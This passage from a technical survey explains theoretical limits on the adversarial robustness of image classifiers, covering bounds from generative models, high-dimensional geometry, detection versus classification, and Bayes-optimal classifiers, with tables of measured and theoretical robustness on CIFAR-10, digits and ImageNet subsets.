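3. B itself accounts for ½ of this, so at least Φ(η) − ½ of the codes are in A but within η of B. The same argument applies with A and B exchanged.

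At least 2Φ(η) − 1 of all images have a code within η of the boundary. This is 2 × 0.841 − 1 ≈ 68% for η = 1 and about 95% for η = 2.

A distance of 1 is short when codes have many dimensions, because a typical code has a length of about √d, which is 10 for 100 dimensions and 100 for 10,000. If the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor L, a latent change of 1 alters the image by at most L. At least 68% of images are then within an ℓ2 distance of L of an image that the classifier puts in the other class.

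More classes make the problem worse. If the classes are equally common, the paper's general formula gives 89% for ten classes and 98% for 1,000, up from 68%. Of all boundary shapes in the latent space, a flat one is the most robust, while a checkerboard of small regions leaves far more images close to a boundary.

The theorem also applies to people, since a person sorting pictures is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision resists small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

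### The CIFAR-10 figure

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit by training a generative adversarial network on CIFAR-10, with 100 numbers in each code. Such a network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They estimated the network's smoothness and found that for 25% of images, no classifier can resist every change whose norm, or length, is up to a tenth of the image's own.

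A change one tenth the size of the image's norm is much larger than the changes usually allowed in this field. If a typical colour value is 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about √3,072 × 0.5 ≈ 28. A tenth of that is 2.8, more than five times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

The table compares the theoretical limit with attacks on three networks. Each figure is the size of change, as a share of the image norm, enough to fool the classifier on a quarter of the images. In the first column of results, the generator must be able to produce the altered image.

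| Classifier | Generated images only | Any change |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% |
| Theoretical limit | 10% | 10% |

Adversarial training made the Wide ResNet ten times as robust to arbitrary changes, but its robustness was still only one-fiftieth of the limit. Part of this gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness. In the latent space, where the limit does not depend on smoothness, it was only about four to six times the measured distances.

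The two columns also differ greatly, and a good generative model could in principle close most of that gap. Fawzi and colleagues consider a classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can produce, much as ABS did with its decoders. If an attacker moves a generated image by a distance r, the replacement is at most r from the altered image, and so at most 2r from the original. An arbitrary change can therefore succeed only if it is at least half as large as the smallest successful change among generated images. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, this would raise the distance for arbitrary changes from 0.020% to at least 0.29%, if the search for the nearest image always succeeded.

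### How close trained networks come to the limit

The smoothness assumption can fail when each class has its own generator. A cat and a dog can then have the same latent code but completely different images, so crossing a boundary in latent space no longer implies a small change in pixels. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit for such generators.

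Their argument starts from the classifier's errors instead of the boundary between classes. Suppose it misclassifies a share α of the clean images in every class. In the latent space, these errors form a region with probability α, and enlarging that region gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, apart from a small allowance for places where the generator isn't smooth:

robust accuracy ≤ 1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L )

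Here ε is the ℓ2 limit on the attack and L again measures how much the generator stretches distances. If α = 5% and ε/L = 1, the formula gives 1 − Φ(−1.64 + 1) ≈ 74%. The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, because it has no error region to enlarge.

Real generators stretch distances much more than this example assumes. For a model of ten ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues estimated L at 14.5 for jeeps. If L is about 15, an attack of size 3.0 corresponds to a latent distance of only 0.2, and a 15% error rate has to rise only to about 20%.

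They then trained networks on generated digits and on generated ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32, and attacked the networks with PGD. The table shows the best robust accuracy of any network they trained.

| Images | ℓ2 limit | Best network | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.0 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Digits | 2.0 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| Digits | 3.0 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1.0 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
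| Ten ImageNet classes | 2.0 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3.0 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

At the largest perturbation limit, the theory allows 80% accuracy on the ImageNet classes, but the best network reached 28%. The true gap is probably wider, because Zhang and colleagues estimated L from random samples, which makes both the estimate and the theoretical accuracy limit too low. For a single generator covering all ten digits, the earlier formula of Fawzi and colleagues ruled out nothing for changes smaller than 3.0.

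Most of the failures must therefore have a cause other than these limits. One clue is that the networks were much more robust when the altered images had to be ones the generator could produce. Most of the successful attacks used images that the generator doesn't produce, and the theory doesn't imply that a classifier must get those wrong. However, generated adversarial examples are difficult to search for, and the search may have missed some.

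Adversarial training has become much more effective on real CIFAR-10 images since 2020, so the early networks had clearly not reached the limit of achievable robustness.

### Does higher resolution make attacks inevitable?

Other pessimistic theorems do not assume that a generator produces the images. Shafahi and colleagues proved one that applies when no class has its images concentrated too densely in a small part of the space of possible images. Under this condition, as the number of pixels grows, almost every image has an adversarial example nearby, even for a perfect classifier.

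*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its images concentrated in a very small volume. The classes must also be far enough apart.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether real images are concentrated in this way. They fitted a box around each class in sets of vegetable seed images, food images and the output of ten image generators, each at several resolutions. For the vegetable seeds, the average side of the box shrank from about 0.45 at 32 × 32 to 0.05 at 96 × 96, on a colour scale from 0 to 1. With classes this concentrated, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero, so it does not rule anything out.

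Each seed class had only 300 original pictures, so the researchers made 30,000 altered copies of them to fit a box in up to 27,648 dimensions. A box around so few independent pictures is probably too small, which weakens the measurement. Still, the assumption behind the theorem looks doubtful for real images.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution rose, even against adversarially trained networks. For a classifier built on CLIP features, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the vegetable images fell by a factor of ten from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. But this measure is an average over colour values, and the larger images have 39 times as many, so the Euclidean length of the change doubled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks explains the trend.

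### Why a nearly perfect model can miss an attack

Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect generative model isn't guaranteed to reject adversarial examples as unlikely images, which could have been a fallback for a classifier that can't avoid them. Their own flow models failed to reject them on CIFAR-10.

They measure the quality of a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution and the true one, in both directions. However small one requires these divergences to be, there is a data distribution and a model that meets the requirement but fails on more than a third of the data. For each of these inputs:

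- the model classifies the original correctly and confidently;
- a change smaller than a chosen size Δ makes it confidently wrong;
- the true class stays the same;
- the model gives the altered input at least the median likelihood, so a test for low likelihood won't reject it.

The theorem requires enough dimensions, and its proof constructs an example. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and Δ is 0.1. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between distances 1 and 1.1 from the centre, with one point in 10,000 inside the ball of radius 1. Nearly all of class 1 lies between distances 2 and 3, with one point in a million inside the same ball. A point inside the ball therefore belongs to class 0 with 99% probability.

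The model describes class 1 perfectly. Its one simplification is to spread the class 0 points evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. In three dimensions, that would put 75% of them within distance 1 of the centre. In 1,000 dimensions the share is 1/1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one part in 10⁴¹, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. Under the model, class 0 points are therefore even rarer than class 1 points inside the inner ball, so it labels everything there as class 1.

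The divergences stay below 0.01 because the mistake affects only one class 0 point in 10,000. But an attacker can take any point in the shell, which holds almost half of all the data, and move it inwards by at most 0.1 so that the model confidently mislabels it. The model also assigns the altered point a far higher likelihood than the original.

The result shows only that a small divergence isn't sufficient for detection, not that every good model fails. The exact model would classify these points correctly, so the example applies only to a nearly ideal classifier. A detector that also rejected unusually high likelihoods, as Mackowiak and colleagues' did, would catch this attack. Fetaya and colleagues note that the example depends on the geometry of the data, and nobody knows whether photographs have a similar geometry.

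A later result gives another reason to doubt that detection is an easy alternative to robust classification. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Given a suspicious image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The clean original is one such image. Any other is within ε of the original, so if the detector is robust, that image's label must also be correct.

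The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument is useful for checking claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

### When the optimal classifier is robust

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) asked which kinds of data make the optimal classifier robust. In the simplest case, two classes have round normal distributions of the same size around different centres. If the centres are far apart compared with the spread of each class, the boundary lies halfway between them, and an attacker has to move almost any image by half the distance between the centres.

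They extended this to data on many flat pieces, which together can approximate a curved surface of natural images. If every piece has the same small amount of noise around it, and the images vary by the same amounts along each piece, the optimal classifier picks the class with the nearest piece. No change smaller than half the gap between the classes can fool it. (The "optimal" diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues was robust for a similar reason, since it put the same noise around every stored image.)

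The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this result. The result is still compatible with that of Fawzi and colleagues, because their smooth generator covers all the classes and so can't leave wide gaps between them like the ones here.

The optimal classifier becomes vulnerable when the classes vary by very different amounts in some direction. Suppose a corner pixel, whose value can be negative, is almost always black in class A, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but has a standard deviation of 1 in class B. If the classifier used only this pixel, its decision boundary would be 0.03 from black. Changing the pixel from black by 0.1 makes the image e⁵⁰ times less likely under class A and barely changes its likelihood under class B. This can outweigh the evidence from the rest of the image, even though the model of both classes is exactly right.

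Richardson and Weiss point out that even a classifier based on the true generative model can be arbitrarily vulnerable. This is a serious problem for the original argument for generative classifiers, and they name analysis by synthesis as an example.

### What trained networks find

To test this, Richardson and Weiss fitted models to real pictures of faces and digits, then generated new pictures from the models. They knew the exact distribution of the new pictures, so they could compute the optimal classifier. They made 12 two-class tasks with faces, such as smiling or not smiling, and 3 with digits.

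On the male/female task, fooling the optimal classifier took an average ℓ2 change of 3.3 when the classes had equal noise. Adding one much noisier component to each class reduced the average to 0.9. Changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible on the faces.

They then trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric data, where they knew a robust and accurate solution existed. The table gives the average change needed on the smiling task.

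| Classifier | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine, exponential kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A support vector machine looks for a boundary as far as possible from the training examples. With the exponential kernel used for Gaussian processes, it can learn the curved boundary this task requires.

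The convolutional network was accurate but vulnerable on all 15 tasks. Making it wider or deeper didn't help, nor did training it on up to a million images. Adversarial training made it robust but considerably less accurate. The data can't be the cause on these tasks, so the vulnerability must come from how the network learns.

That conclusion is harder to draw for real photographs. The support vector machine was also more robust than the convolutional network on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower on average. The evidence for its robustness also comes from attacks, not a proof. Real classes may well be asymmetric, in which case the most accurate classifier might not be robust. For example, the sky behind aeroplanes probably varies less than the foliage behind birds.

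### The best classifier under attack

If accuracy and robustness can conflict, the natural target is the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack, called the adversarial Bayes classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies the lowest loss that any classifier, including a generative one, can achieve against an attacker with a given perturbation limit.

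*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) proves that the best classifier under attack approaches the ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier as the perturbation limit shrinks to zero, so the two are almost the same for weak attacks. At larger limits, several classifiers may be optimal under attack, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which they differ in clean accuracy. Choosing carefully among them could therefore reduce the clean accuracy lost by making a classifier robust.

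Learning such a classifier is a separate problem. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that classifiers whose decision boundaries stay far from the data need overparameterization, meaning more parameters than fitting the training data requires. Its analysis relies on an isoperimetric assumption about the data, like the one behind the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, but the resulting limit applies to model size rather than to the ideal classifier.
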